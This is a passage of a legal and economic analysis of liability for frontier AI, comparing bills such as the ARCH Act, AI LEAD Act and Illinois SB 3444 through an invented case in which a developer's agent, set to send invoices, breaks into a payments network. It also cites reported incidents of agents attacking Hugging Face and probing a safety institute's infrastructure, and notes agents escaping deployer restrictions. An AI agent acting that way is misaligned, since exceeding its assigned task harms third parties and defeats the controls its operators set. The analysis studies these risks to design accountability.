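Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of hacking skill every year. A model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train in 2026 would take 5 × 10^25 in 2028, half the statute's threshold of 10^26. A smaller company could then train an agent as capable as D's and stay outside the statute. Meanwhile, as computing gets cheaper, the statute could cover more developers whose models pass 10^26 but are no longer remarkable.

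SB 3444's alternative test, $100 million in computing costs, would not help for long. It covers models that the 10^26-operation test misses only while a dollar buys fewer than 10^18 operations. Once a dollar buys more than that, any model that costs $100 million to train also exceeds 10^26 operations.

California's legislators expected something like this. They wrote in the findings of SB 53 that the law should avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but also that these companies' models "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and may need more legislation. This is a reasonable compromise for a law about publishing and reporting, because the state knows least about the newest models. It suits liability less well, because a model that can break into a payments network could do N the same harm even after other companies have built stronger models.

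Rapid gains in capability make these definitions more urgent. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures software tasks by how long they take a skilled human and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A later METR correction, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), lowered recent values by up to 20 per cent, which still leaves a roughly fiftyfold increase in 29 months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for a version of this measure that requires 80 per cent success.

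Researchers dispute what such measurements mean, and a model that can do tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous. Still, breaking into a well-defended network usually takes many steps, so the ability to complete long tasks is relevant to N. If the length of the tasks models can complete doubled every four months, it would grow eightfold in a year and 64-fold in two. A legislature can easily take that long to pass a bill and bring it into force.

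### Rules and standards

A drafter can specify in advance which systems and harms are covered, or leave a court to decide after an accident. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, calls the first approach a rule and the second a standard. In his water pollution example from *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997), a rule lists the substances that nobody may release into the water supply, while a standard forbids the release of hazardous substances and leaves a court to decide after a release whether the substance was hazardous.

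A threshold of 10^26 operations is a rule, while the duty to take reasonable care is a standard. The ARCH Act's requirement that a model be capable of causing catastrophic harm is mostly a standard too. The difference is one of degree, since a statute can give a partial list or some criteria and leave the rest to the courts. It is also separate from how detailed a law is. Kaplow points out that tax codes, which are rules, take account of far more circumstances than a jury would if simply asked how much tax a person should pay.

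Rules generally cost more to write than standards, because someone has to study the problem first. Standards cost more to use, because every company has to predict what a court will decide and the court has to investigate for itself. Kaplow concludes that rules tend to be better for conduct that is common, since lawmakers study the problem once and everyone can use the result. Standards tend to be better where each situation is unusual.

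This suggests treating AI developers and deployers differently. Only a few companies train frontier models, they can afford expert advice, and a billion-dollar accident would probably be unlike earlier ones. These conditions favour a standard for deciding whether a model is dangerous enough to cover. Businesses like B are far more numerous and know much less about the models they use, so they would benefit more from a fixed list of precautions.

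Rapid change seems to favour standards even more strongly, because a court in 2029 can apply the words "capable of causing catastrophic harm" to a 2029 model without any amendment. Kaplow's analysis gives two reasons for caution:

- Lawmakers can revise rules too, as they often do with tax codes. The prospect of revision makes a rule less valuable, but people can still use its guidance in the meantime.
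- A standard whose meaning shifts with the facts is harder to predict. A judgment about a 2027 model might tell developers little about a 2029 one, and a court that waits for cases learns only from the accidents that reach it, when a commissioned study could examine many models before any accident.

So the choice between a rule and a standard depends heavily on how fast lawmakers can revise a rule. If a legislature would take three years to change a number, a standard is probably better despite the uncertainty, but a rule looks much more attractive if a regulator could change the number in three months. Kaplow notes that if everyone expects courts to rely on a recent government study, a standard works almost like a rule that incorporates the study. A public body could make a capability test more predictable in this way by regularly publishing which models can break into well-defended networks.

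### Keeping a definition up to date

The ARCH Act relies on a capability-based definition and has no expiry or updating clause. It covers models that can perform tasks in at least two areas, such as language and planning, and are capable of causing harm on the catastrophic scale. This definition should remain usable as capabilities change, but it is hard to apply in advance. A model's capability is clear once it has caused 100 deaths, but until then developers, insurers and investors have to guess whether it could cause such harm.

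The bill also keeps a compute threshold, in square brackets for each state to consider, but applies it to the developer instead of the model. If a company has ever used more than 10^26 operations in a training run, its smaller models are covered too if they are dangerous enough. The bill can therefore cover efficient models from large companies, but it would not cover a newcomer that reached the same ability with 5 × 10^25 operations.

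A drafter could combine the two tests differently, by presuming that any model above 10^26 operations is covered and letting N prove that a smaller one was just as capable. This would leave small developers, but not large ones, uncertain whether they were covered. That may be unfair to a start-up, but a purely numerical threshold low enough to include its dangerous models would also include many harmless ones.

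Periodic review creates much less uncertainty. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It must consider whether developers could tell before training that a definition covers them, how simple the definition is, and whether outsiders could verify it. But the department can only advise the legislature, and the required review covers only the definitions of frontier models and developers, not the figures of 50 people and $1 billion.

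Illinois would review more but start later. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), in an engrossed version from before enactment, would have the state's emergency management agency report every year from January 2029 and let it recommend updates to any part of the law. The first report would come two years after the law takes effect, long enough for a measure that doubles every four months to grow 64-fold. Reviews like these leave companies with a stable rule, but it may be out of date for years if legislators ignore the advice.

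Delegation is faster because a regulator can change the definition without new legislation. New York's RAISE Act gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. General authority may not be enough to change a definition that the legislature wrote, so a drafter who wants the regulator to have that power should grant it expressly. The drawback of delegation is that D might start training under one threshold and finish under another. A notice period would reduce that problem but make changes somewhat slower.

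An expiry date forces legislators to revisit the statute, but it also favors whoever wants the provision gone. If strict liability were set to expire in 2030, developers could end it by blocking its renewal, and victims' advocates could end an expiring immunity the same way. Expiry can also depend on an event. All of SB 3444 would stop applying once the federal government adopted "overlapping requirements" for frontier developers. The bill doesn't define "overlapping", so after a federal reporting rule came into force, D might not know whether it still had immunity until a court decided.

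Fixed dollar amounts need a different kind of update. At 3 per cent annual inflation, $1 billion in ten years would be worth about $744 million in today's money, so the threshold would gradually cover smaller accidents even if no one intended it to. A clause that adjusts the figure for inflation each year would solve this with almost no loss of certainty, because everyone could calculate the new threshold.

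A drafter who allows any of these changes must also decide which version of the definition applies to an accident. Suppose D releases its agent in 2027, a revised definition covers it in 2028, and the agent breaks into N in 2029. Kaplow argues that applying new law to past conduct makes sense when the government discovers a danger that already existed, because developers who expect this have a reason to look for dangers themselves. It makes less sense when circumstances have changed and the original decision was sound. D still controls the agent in 2029 and could have withdrawn it, so applying the 2028 definition seems fair. If D had instead released the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, it could not have taken them back, and the case for using the definition in force at release would be stronger.

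## Deciding which company in the chain pays

A statute that covers an accident must also settle who pays for it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). That principle is easy to apply when one company both builds and runs the system, as OpenAI did when its agents attacked Hugging Face. It is harder to apply to N's accident, because D trained the agent and B put it to work. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, points out that developers and deployers both shape how a model behaves, and that there are few precedents on who owes damages for a rogue agent.

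Up to five parties may have contributed to a harm:

- the developer;
- a company that modifies the model, for instance by fine-tuning it (training it further on new data);
- the deployer;
- the user, who gives the agent instructions;
- a developer that releases open weights, meaning that it publishes the model's weights so that anyone can download, run and change it.

### The cheapest avoider

A common answer in the economics of law is to charge the party that could have avoided the harm at the lowest cost, which gives that party an incentive to be careful. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called this party the cheapest cost avoider.

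In the invented accident, D could have prevented the break-in with a $5 million safeguard. Suppose B could also have prevented it by spending $100,000 to confine the agent to B's own billing system. B's precaution costs far less for a single business, but D's safeguard would protect every business that uses the agent against the same failure. If 200 businesses use it and each would have to spend $100,000, their precautions would cost $20 million in total, making D the cheapest avoider. The two approaches cost the same at 50 businesses.

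The test works less well when neither precaution is enough alone. B's restrictions may fail if the agent is good at escaping them, and D's safeguard may fail if B gives the agent an administrator's password. Both companies then need a reason to be careful, and a rule that makes only one of them pay removes the other's reason.

Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, divides the relevant decisions into five layers, according to The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*: the system's objective, its training, its deployment, the user's instructions, and monitoring after release. In N's case, D decided the objective and training, B decided the permissions, and both could have monitored the agent. Hilbert's proposed framework helps identify who decided what, but it doesn't provide a formula for turning those decisions into percentages.

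The main argument for charging deployers is that they control permissions and context. Dickinson Wright explains that an agent needs credentials, accounts and system access before it can do anything useful. The business that runs the agent decides which of these to supply. B knows that its agent only needs to send invoices, while D may not know whether a given customer is a billing company or a hospital. If B never had to pay, it would have little reason to deny the agent risky but convenient access.

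The argument for making developers pay is that they control training and safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a companion to its ARCH Act, finds that developers have "functionally exclusive access" to design choices, training data and evaluation results, and concludes that they are best placed to prevent harm. These are an advocacy group's assertions, but the one about access is hard to dispute when the developer keeps the model on its own servers. B cannot retrain D's model, and it can read D's test results only if D shares them. The conclusion about preventing harm is less secure, because D could know everything about its model and still not know that B had given the model an administrator's password.

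It makes most sense for the user to pay when they deliberately use an agent to commit a crime. The Fulcrum describes a federal policy framework under which developers would not be responsible when a third party misuses their tools. However, criminals are often hard to find and unable to pay, so a victim might be left with nobody to sue. LawAI, a legal research organisation, told a group of senators that existing law will do too little to deter malicious and criminal misuse. Deliberate misuse is hardly an issue in N's accident, since B's staff gave the agent an ordinary task and nobody asked it to break into anything.

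The AI Agent Accountability Act, the anti-hacking bill from October 2026, sets a separate test for each company. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, a business that runs an agent would be liable if it knowingly ran one that recklessly caused hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that the agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Separate tests suit accidents that both companies could have helped prevent. But if both are liable, the law still has to decide what happens if one can't pay.

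### Three ways to divide the bill

Suppose a court finds D 70 per cent and B 30 per cent at fault for N's $300 million loss, so D's share is $210 million and B's is $90 million. D can pay any award, but B has only $40 million.

Under several-only liability, each company pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, N can collect the whole loss from either company, which must then try to recover the other's share from that company. Channelling directs all claims to one party, here D, and bars claims against everyone else. Congress used a form of channelling for nuclear accidents.

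| Rule | D pays in the end | B pays in the end | N receives | N's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several-only | $210 million | $40 million | $250 million | $50 million |
| Joint and several | $260 million | $40 million | $300 million | None |
| Channelling to D | $300 million | Nothing | $300 million | None |

Under several-only liability, N bears the loss of the $50 million that B owes but does not have, whereas under joint liability D bears it. Channelling also relieves B of the $40 million it could have paid.

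Someone has to bear the $50 million that B can't pay. D could fairly complain that joint liability makes it pay this on top of its own share of the blame, but D chose B as a customer and could have checked its finances or required it to buy insurance. N had no part in the accident and never chose to deal with B. If an accident like this has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, B's lack of money costs D an average of $50,000 a year under joint liability, which D can add to B's $2 million fee. Under several-only liability, D has no such reason to care whether its customers could pay for the harm they help to cause.

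The complaint is stronger when the deployer is the richer company. Suppose D were a start-up with $50 million and B a large bank, with fault still split 70/30. Under several-only liability, N would receive $50 million from D and $90 million from the bank, or $140 million in total. Under joint liability, N would receive the full $300 million, but the bank would pay $250 million of it, or 83 per cent of the loss for 30 per cent of the fault. Channelling liability to D would be worst for N, which would collect $50 million and have no claim against the bank.

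Many American states have limited joint and several liability because of results like the bank's. Some apply it only to defendants above a certain share of fault. If the threshold were 50 per cent, N could still collect everything from D in the original accident but would be $160 million short in the reversed one. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* reports that some state proposals on AI would make developers and deployers jointly liable, while others would protect companies that follow recognised risk management practices.

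Channelling is attractive mainly because it is simple. N has one company to sue, that company knows it needs to insure the whole risk, and nobody spends years arguing over whether B's share of the fault was 20 or 40 per cent. But B has less reason to spend $100,000 on restricting its agent. A statute could reduce this problem by letting D recover some of the money from B if B was reckless, although that would bring back part of the argument over fault.

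### How the proposals divide responsibility

The Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act makes only developers liable for catastrophic harm, while its companion product liability bill also covers distributors and deployers. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* treats AI systems as products and makes deployers liable only in particular circumstances. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it on 29 September 2025, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*.

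| | ARCH Act | AI LEAD Act | Frontier AI Product Liability Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Strictly liable for catastrophic harm | Liable for carelessness, broken express warranties or an unreasonably dangerous defect | Liable as the manufacturer of a defective model |
| Deployer | Exempt under the Act, but other claims survive | Liable if it substantially modifies or intentionally misuses the system, or if the developer cannot answer for the harm | Liable if its conduct was a proximate cause of the harm |
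| Company that modifies the model | Liable only if it is itself a frontier developer | Liable as a developer if the change is substantial and the original developer did not authorise or reasonably anticipate it | Replaces the developer as manufacturer if the change was substantial, unforeseeable and the cause of the harm |
| More than one responsible company | Joint and several liability among developers | Each is liable for the portion that it caused | Joint and several liability across the chain |
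| Open weights | Separate clause covering five years from release | No separate clause | A frontier developer that releases weights counts as a manufacturer |

The ARCH Act's "chain of development" includes developers that trained, fine-tuned or released the model or an earlier version of it, unless their contribution was too remote. A victim can collect full damages from any one of them, and that developer can then seek reimbursement from the others according to how much each contributed to the harm. This makes sense when, for example, one large developer builds a model and another trains it to find security flaws. Otherwise, the victim of a cyberattack that used the model would have to work out which company's training made the attack possible.

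The Act deals less well with smaller companies that modify models. Its chain includes only frontier developers. A small firm that stripped the safeguards out of D's model would probably fall below the compute threshold, so D could be strictly liable for the resulting harm. The companion bill also covers any company that controls a frontier model, however little computing power it has used, so it would cover a small firm with a dangerous enough model.

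The ARCH Act exempts deployers from liability under the Act but preserves claims against them under other laws, so it does not fully channel liability to developers. If N's loss counted as a disruption of critical infrastructure, N could sue D under the Act and B for negligence. N would have little reason to sue B if D could pay, because D would owe the whole loss without any proof of carelessness. The Act's contribution clause lets D recover only from other responsible developers, so B might well pay nothing, much as it would under full channelling, unless D found another legal way to recover from it.

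The Act's list of exempt parties refers to people who use, resell or build on a "high-capability AI model", a term the Act does not define. The phrase may be left over from an earlier draft, because the definition of "frontier AI model" ends by listing what is not a "high-capability AI model". This matters less to B, because a general sentence before the list uses the defined term and already exempts everyone in the chain except frontier developers. But the clause on open weights also uses the undefined term, so a developer that had released weights could dispute what the clause covers. Replacing "high-capability" with "frontier" throughout would fix this.

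The AI LEAD Act would help N by counting financial injury as harm, which avoids the usual difficulty with lost revenue. But N might not be able to sue. The bill defines a claimant as any person, including a corporation, and one of its headings refers to harm to a "business or consumer", yet the section that creates the right to sue lists only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. A court might read the omission as an oversight. Changing "individual" to "person" in that section would remove the doubt.

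If N could sue, B's position would depend on what it had done wrong:

- If B carelessly gave the agent too much access, that is neither a substantial modification nor intentional misuse. The court would have to dismiss B from the federal case on request, as long as D was a party, within the court's jurisdiction and able to pay. The bill has no clause that reduces D's liability to account for B's ordinary carelessness, so N would have a good argument for collecting the full $300 million from D.
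- If B substantially modified the agent and D was also at fault, the bill would make them "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". Joint liability means liability for the whole, so the second half of this phrase contradicts the first. On a literal reading D would owe $210 million and B $90 million, and N would again be $50 million short.
- If D were insolvent or out of the court's reach, B could have to stand in for it and owe everything that D would have owed, even if B had done nothing wrong.

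The stand-in rule is worth only $40 million to N, because that is all B has. It would matter much more in the reversed example, where N could pursue the bank for the full loss. The bank could then seek reimbursement from the start-up, but it would recover little from an insolvent one. The rule seems harsh on a careful deployer, though it gives businesses a reason to check that a developer has money or insurance before they buy from it.

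Senator Peter Welch joined the AI LEAD Act's sponsors in March 2026, according to PolicyRisk. Another Senate proposal uses a similar test and would make deployers liable as developers if they modify or misuse a system, Mondaq reports. So lawmakers may still adopt the distinction between ordinary and abnormal use even if the AI LEAD Act does not pass.

Representative Lori Trahan's Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act, is at an earlier stage. She released it on 7 October 2026 as a discussion draft, a text circulated before a bill is formally introduced, according to Targeted News Service. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, and Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. Such strict liability for D would remove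 one of N's main difficulties, but a drafter would still have to decide separately whether N can also sue B and whether D can recover B's share.

### Developers that release open weights

Open weights make it harder to decide who should pay. Once B has downloaded the weights, D can no longer watch for signs of trouble or block B's account, and B can remove the safeguards. Charging D for what B does next seems to conflict with the principle of charging the party that can prevent the harm.

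Another objection to strict liability is that it can deter developers from publishing model weights even when doing so would do far more good than harm. A developer that sells access can raise its prices to cover expected damages, but one that gives its weights away cannot. Suppose a release would be worth $500 million to users, cause $100 million of harm on average, and bring the developer $50 million in publicity and related business. Under strict liability, the developer would keep the weights private because it would expect to lose $50 million by publishing them. Researchers and small companies would go without a model they could have studied and adapted, and the few companies that sell access might face less competition.

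The reply is that the developer makes the most important decision, which is whether to release the weights. It can test what the model does with its safeguards removed, publish a less capable version, or wait until other companies have fixed the security flaws that the model can find. If the release in the example would cause $600 million of harm instead of $100 million, it would do more harm than good, yet a developer with no liability would still gain $50 million from it. The person who later misuses the model may also be anonymous or unable to pay damages.

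Both arguments seem partly right, and the choice between them depends on how much harm a model could cause. The lost benefits probably matter more for a model that could do little damage. But if a model could shut down a payments network, the fact that its release can't be undone is a good reason to make the developer bear at least some of the risk. Liability is a blunt way to do this because it makes the developer pay for the harm without paying it for the public benefit, but a government could support valuable releases separately.

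The ARCH Act takes a middle position by making a frontier developer that releases weights strictly liable for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm from any use of the model, or of a model derived from it, within five years of release. The time limit lets the developer stop setting money aside after five years, and it may exclude few victims if defences can handle a five-year-old model by then. But the developer would not be strictly liable to someone harmed in the sixth year by a new model that another company had built from the old weights.

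It is also unclear whether the five-year limit would hold. The Act's general rule makes every frontier developer in the chain strictly liable, expressly including those that release weights, with no time limit or foreseeability test. A victim in the sixth year could sue under the general rule, and the developer would reply that the more specific clause, with its five-year limit, should prevail. If the drafters mean that clause to be a limit, they should state that it is the only basis for strict liability over open weights.

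The companion bill would let a developer avoid liability if it proved that someone else had substantially altered its model. The exception would not cover changes that the developer "knew or should have known the release would enable". Removing safeguards from open models is common enough that few developers who release them could claim not to have foreseen it. The AI LEAD Act could have a similar result, since a change does not count as a substantial modification if the developer reasonably anticipated it.

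The AI LEAD Act would require foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers, but a victim might still be unable to bring a developer before an American court or collect a judgment from it. An American business that ran the developer's open-weight model could then have to pay for the developer's mistakes in its place, even if the business had downloaded the model for free.

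## Choosing between fault, strict liability and conditional immunity

Even if D is the company to sue, it might have to pay only when it was careless, whenever its agent causes harm, or only when its conduct was worse than careless. The table compares four rules, assuming N can prove that D's agent caused N's loss. Recklessness roughly means knowing about a serious risk and taking it anyway.

| Rule | D took reasonable care | D was careless | D was reckless |
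|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | D does not pay | D pays | D pays |
| Strict liability | D pays | D pays | D pays |
| Conditional immunity, as in Illinois's SB 3444 | D does not pay | D does not pay, if it met the conditions and the harm was large enough | D pays |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | D does not pay | D pays, if it had reason to know that the agent could hack | D pays |

### The Hand test

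American lawyers often explain reasonable care through *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York Harbor, struck a tanker and sank while the man responsible for it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on how likely the barge was to break away, how serious the injury would be if it did, and how burdensome adequate precautions would be. Economists usually apply this Hand test to one precaution at a time. A company is negligent if it leaves out a precaution that costs less than the expected loss it would prevent (the probability of an accident multiplied by the damage).

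Suppose that D's agent has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing N's $300 million loss, and that D could halve this chance by spending $2 million a year. Negligence law requires this precaution because it would reduce the expected loss by more than it costs, from $6 million a year to $3 million. It would not require D to spend another $4 million a year to remove the remaining risk, because that would prevent only $3 million of expected loss.

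Courts rarely have such neat figures. Nobody has a long enough record of agents breaking into payments networks to tell whether the yearly risk is 2 per cent or 0.2 per cent. At 0.2 per cent, halving the risk would save only $300,000 a year, and D could reasonably skip the precaution. Judges and juries therefore rely on other evidence. They treat the breach of a safety statute or industry standards as a strong sign of carelessness, as van der Merwe and colleagues explain. This helps N if D did less than its rivals, but not if every developer skips the same precaution. Hand faced that problem in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). He held tug owners responsible for lacking working radios that could have warned them of a storm. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but he thought a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a precaution.

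### Care and activity

The Hand test covers how carefully D runs its agent, but not how widely D licenses it. Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) distinguishes the level of care from the level of activity. A court can judge whether a driver was watching the road, but it does not usually ask whether the trip was worth making. A careful driver who doubles her mileage roughly doubles the risk to pedestrians, but under negligence she is not liable for the added harm.

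Suppose that licensing the agent is worth $2 million a year to D after it has paid for the precaution.

| $ million a year | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| D's expected damages without the precaution | 6 | 6 |
| D's expected damages with the precaution | 0 | 3 |
| Value of the activity to D after it pays for the precaution | 2 | 2 |
| D's gain from continuing | 2 | −1 |
| Expected loss that victims bear if D continues | 3 | 0 |

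D would take the precaution under either rule, because it costs $2 million and reduces D's expected damages by more than that. The remaining $3 million of expected loss falls on victims under negligence and on D under strict liability. Under negligence, D gains $2 million a year and continues, although the activity does $1 million more harm than it is worth to D. Under strict liability, D would lose $1 million a year and would stop. If the activity were worth $8 million instead, D would continue under both rules, and the choice of rule would affect only who bears the loss.

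Strict liability also encourages precautions that a court would never hear about. Suppose D could spend $400,000 a year on a change to its training methods that no outsider would notice, and that this would lower the risk from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent, preventing $600,000 of expected loss. Under strict liability D would make the change because it would be $200,000 better off. Under negligence D could skip the change and save the $400,000, because N's lawyers would not know to ask about it.

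Shavell's comparison is less favourable to strict liability when victims can also reduce the risk. If N could count on full compensation, it would have little reason to fix its own security holes. A comparative fault defence would restore that reason, but N would still have no reason to limit its exposure to other companies' agents. Under negligence, N bears the remaining loss, so it has a reason to consider both. This objection to strict liability seems modest in N's case, because a payments network has to connect to other businesses.

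Strict liability creates a bigger problem when a developer cannot charge for all the benefits of its activity, as with open weights, because it can then stop an activity that does more good than harm. Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School sees this as a reason to prefer negligence, which is more sensitive to such benefits (Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Under negligence, courts can consider public benefits when they decide what care was reasonable, whereas a strictly liable developer pays for the harm however much good it does for others.

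### Is frontier AI abnormally dangerous?

A court could make D strictly liable without new legislation if it decided that frontier AI, like blasting, is an abnormally dangerous activity. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues for strict liability and punitive damages in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. He told Politico that scientists understand fairly well which rules prevent nuclear disasters but have no comparable consensus about AI (PPC Land (2026)). If nobody knows which precautions are adequate, a developer could take every precaution that a court would call reasonable and still leave a serious risk.

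Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, applies a similar argument to hacking. Models are quickly getting better at exploiting security flaws, and their guardrails are bound to be imperfect because the systems are complex, accept almost any input and keep changing. Some risk to digital infrastructure remains however careful the developer is, just as a careful blaster cannot be sure where every piece of rock will land. Porcaro would let victims recover the whole loss from either the company hosting the model or its user. He also expects trials to become simpler, since a jury would no longer have to decide what reasonable care means at the frontier of research.

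Porcaro calls the Hugging Face breach a perfect example, but he also says that OpenAI tested the model with few safeguards. A breach that follows poor precautions is better evidence of negligence than of a danger that care cannot remove. In his other example, a model tried to break into the UK AI Security Institute's testing infrastructure. That is stronger evidence of such a danger if the institute had taken good precautions. N would want to find several incidents that happened despite good precautions.

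N would also have to show that the doctrine covers its loss. Courts have traditionally applied it to activities that threaten injury or property damage, and Porcaro concedes that financial loss and data theft fit less well. An agent that shut down a hospital's ventilators would make a stronger test case than one that emptied a payments network. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, judges are also reluctant to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, and usually won't apply the doctrine to a manufacturer after a dangerous object has left its control. D could argue that its agent was in B's hands. N could reply that D still ran the model on its own servers and could have shut it off. That reply would not work against a developer that had released the model's weights.

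Another objection is that AI is in common use, which would exclude it under the current *Restatement*. Whether that is true depends on how a court describes the activity. Using an AI model to write invoices is about as common as driving, but only a handful of companies train frontier models. If N's complaint is that D trained an agent with dangerous hacking skills and gave it too few safeguards, the relevant activity is D's. N's argument would be weaker against B, which did what many other businesses do.

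Opponents also say that AI is too valuable to burden with strict liability. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable, while Senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst emphasised the need to keep up with China (Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026)). The Indiana court said of blasting that a useful business can cover accidents through its prices. The same is true of AI, except for benefits that D cannot charge for. National security might be one such benefit, but the government could pay for it directly, as it does when it buys weapons.

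### Evidence on liability and innovation

Some of the most relevant evidence on whether strict liability would discourage useful AI comes from medical implants. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, patients with failed jaw implants sued DuPont because the implants' maker, Vitek, had gone bankrupt. DuPont had supplied only a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. It won nearly all the cases but spent tens of millions of dollars defending itself. Suppliers also faced lawsuits over silicone breast implants, and several stopped selling materials for permanent implants.

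In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo compared patenting in implants with patenting in other medical technologies, before and after suppliers' legal risk jumped around 1990. This comparison helps to remove the influence of anything that affected medical technology in general, such as a change in health spending. Implant patenting fell by about a third relative to the other technologies. The researchers found no significant fall in polymer patenting, so the damage occurred among the companies that depended on the suppliers.

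The same thing could happen to businesses that build on frontier models. If D expected $3 million a year in damages from customers who bring in only $2 million, it might refuse to license agents for payments work. But leaving the implant market cost DuPont little, because implants were a tiny part of its business. AI models are most of what a company like OpenAI sells, so it has more reason than DuPont had to make its product safer or charge more for it.

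The study also has limits as an argument against liability in general. Patents measure how much companies invent, not whether the inventions are worth their risks, and an implant that companies decided not to develop might have harmed its patients. DuPont's losses came mostly from defending claims that failed, so a clearer rule might have prevented them. In 1998 Congress passed such a rule, protecting most suppliers of implant materials but leaving implant makers liable. An earlier study of American manufacturers by W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore, *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), found that low to moderate liability costs went with more product innovation and very high costs with less. One explanation is that companies facing some liability invest in safer designs. The effect on AI innovation would then depend on the size of the expected damages, and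 nobody has yet measured that effect for frontier developers.

### How liability can discourage developers from looking for danger

Ramakrishnan defends negligence but thinks courts should adapt it to AI in two ways. They should let victims recover for financial or emotional harm when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. They should also let a claim reach the jury without further proof of carelessness when a model does something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional tort, or clearly fails to perform as safely as people could legitimately expect. American product liability law already has a similar doctrine for products that malfunction. Both changes would help N, which lost money because an agent did something that would have been a crime if a human had done it. N could seek its lost revenue and would not need to identify the exact safeguard that D left out.

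But Ramakrishnan does not think that better liability rules would be enough. Ramakrishnan's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The risks of frontier AI are new, and people understand them poorly.
2. Society relies heavily on the developers to discover and reduce these risks, and to a large extent it has no choice.
3. The threat of lawsuits gives developers a reason not to investigate the risks or disclose what they find.
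4. Liability on its own can therefore be perverse, because it discourages the research that safety depends on.
5. Neither courts nor legislatures can adequately solve this by changing the liability rules, so government bodies or neutral outside experts need the power to check, before any accident, that developers are investigating and reducing the risks.

A negligence rule illustrates the third step. Suppose D can discover the $2 million precaution only through a study that costs $500,000 a year. If D skips the study, N has a 40 per cent chance of proving that D should have known better, so D expects to pay $2.4 million a year (40 per cent of $6 million). The study and the precaution together cost $2.5 million. D therefore saves $100,000 a year by skipping the study, even though the study and the precaution would have prevented $3 million of expected loss.

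Strict liability solves part of this problem. If D had to pay whether or not it knew of the danger, ignorance would cost it $6 million a year, while the study, the precaution and the remaining damages would cost $5.5 million, so D would run the study. It would still have a reason to keep the results private and to avoid records that connected its agent to a particular loss, because N cannot collect without identifying the company responsible.

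The evidence on whether liability discourages disclosure is mixed. OpenAI published a long technical report on the Hugging Face breach despite the risk of lawsuits, which suggests that companies also disclose for other reasons, such as protecting their reputations. But California's lawsuit uses the 80 incidents that OpenAI itself reported to the state, and another developer's lawyers might conclude that they should report as little as the law allows.

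### Immunity in exchange for safety reports

One possible answer is conditional immunity, which rewards disclosure with protection from lawsuits. Courts usually treat compliance with safety rules as necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability, whereas conditional immunity makes it sufficient. If the conditions require real investigation, developers no longer need to fear what they might find, and the public learns about risks earlier. But victims lose their claims, so the value of the arrangement depends on how good the conditions are.

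SB 3444 in Illinois proposed such a bargain for harms of at least 100 casualties or $1 billion. Under the bill's text from the Illinois General Assembly, D would be immune if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had done two things:

- published a safety and security protocol, with a high-level summary of how it tests for dangers, reduces them, secures its models and monitors them, and followed that protocol before releasing the model;
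- published a transparency report at the time of release, with a summary of its test results and of its response to any risks it found.

A developer that already had a similar protocol could instead agree to follow the European Union's safety requirements, or give a federal agency access to its models for testing. It could also comply with a substantially similar framework in another state.

These conditions require little of D. The protocol must describe whether and how the developer uses outside testers, so D could write that it uses none. D could also redact trade secrets and security details. On a literal reading, D must follow its protocol only until it releases the model, so it might keep its immunity even after it stopped monitoring the agent. D wouldn't need to publish either document if it did not reasonably foresee that the model would differ materially from one it had already evaluated.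 The conditions are also poorly suited to models that a company uses only internally, because they refer to a release. Dickinson Wright notes that OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face breach mainly to an internal research model.

The immunity would matter most when D was careless but not reckless. Suppose the break-in cost N $1.2 billion instead of $300 million, with the same yearly probabilities. The $2 million precaution would then prevent $12 million of expected loss a year. If D left it out without realising the danger, a court might well find D careless but not reckless, and N would have no claim against D. N could still sue B, but B's $40 million would cover only about 3% of the loss. D would also have no financial reason to run the $500,000 study, since discovering the danger and ignoring it could make D reckless.

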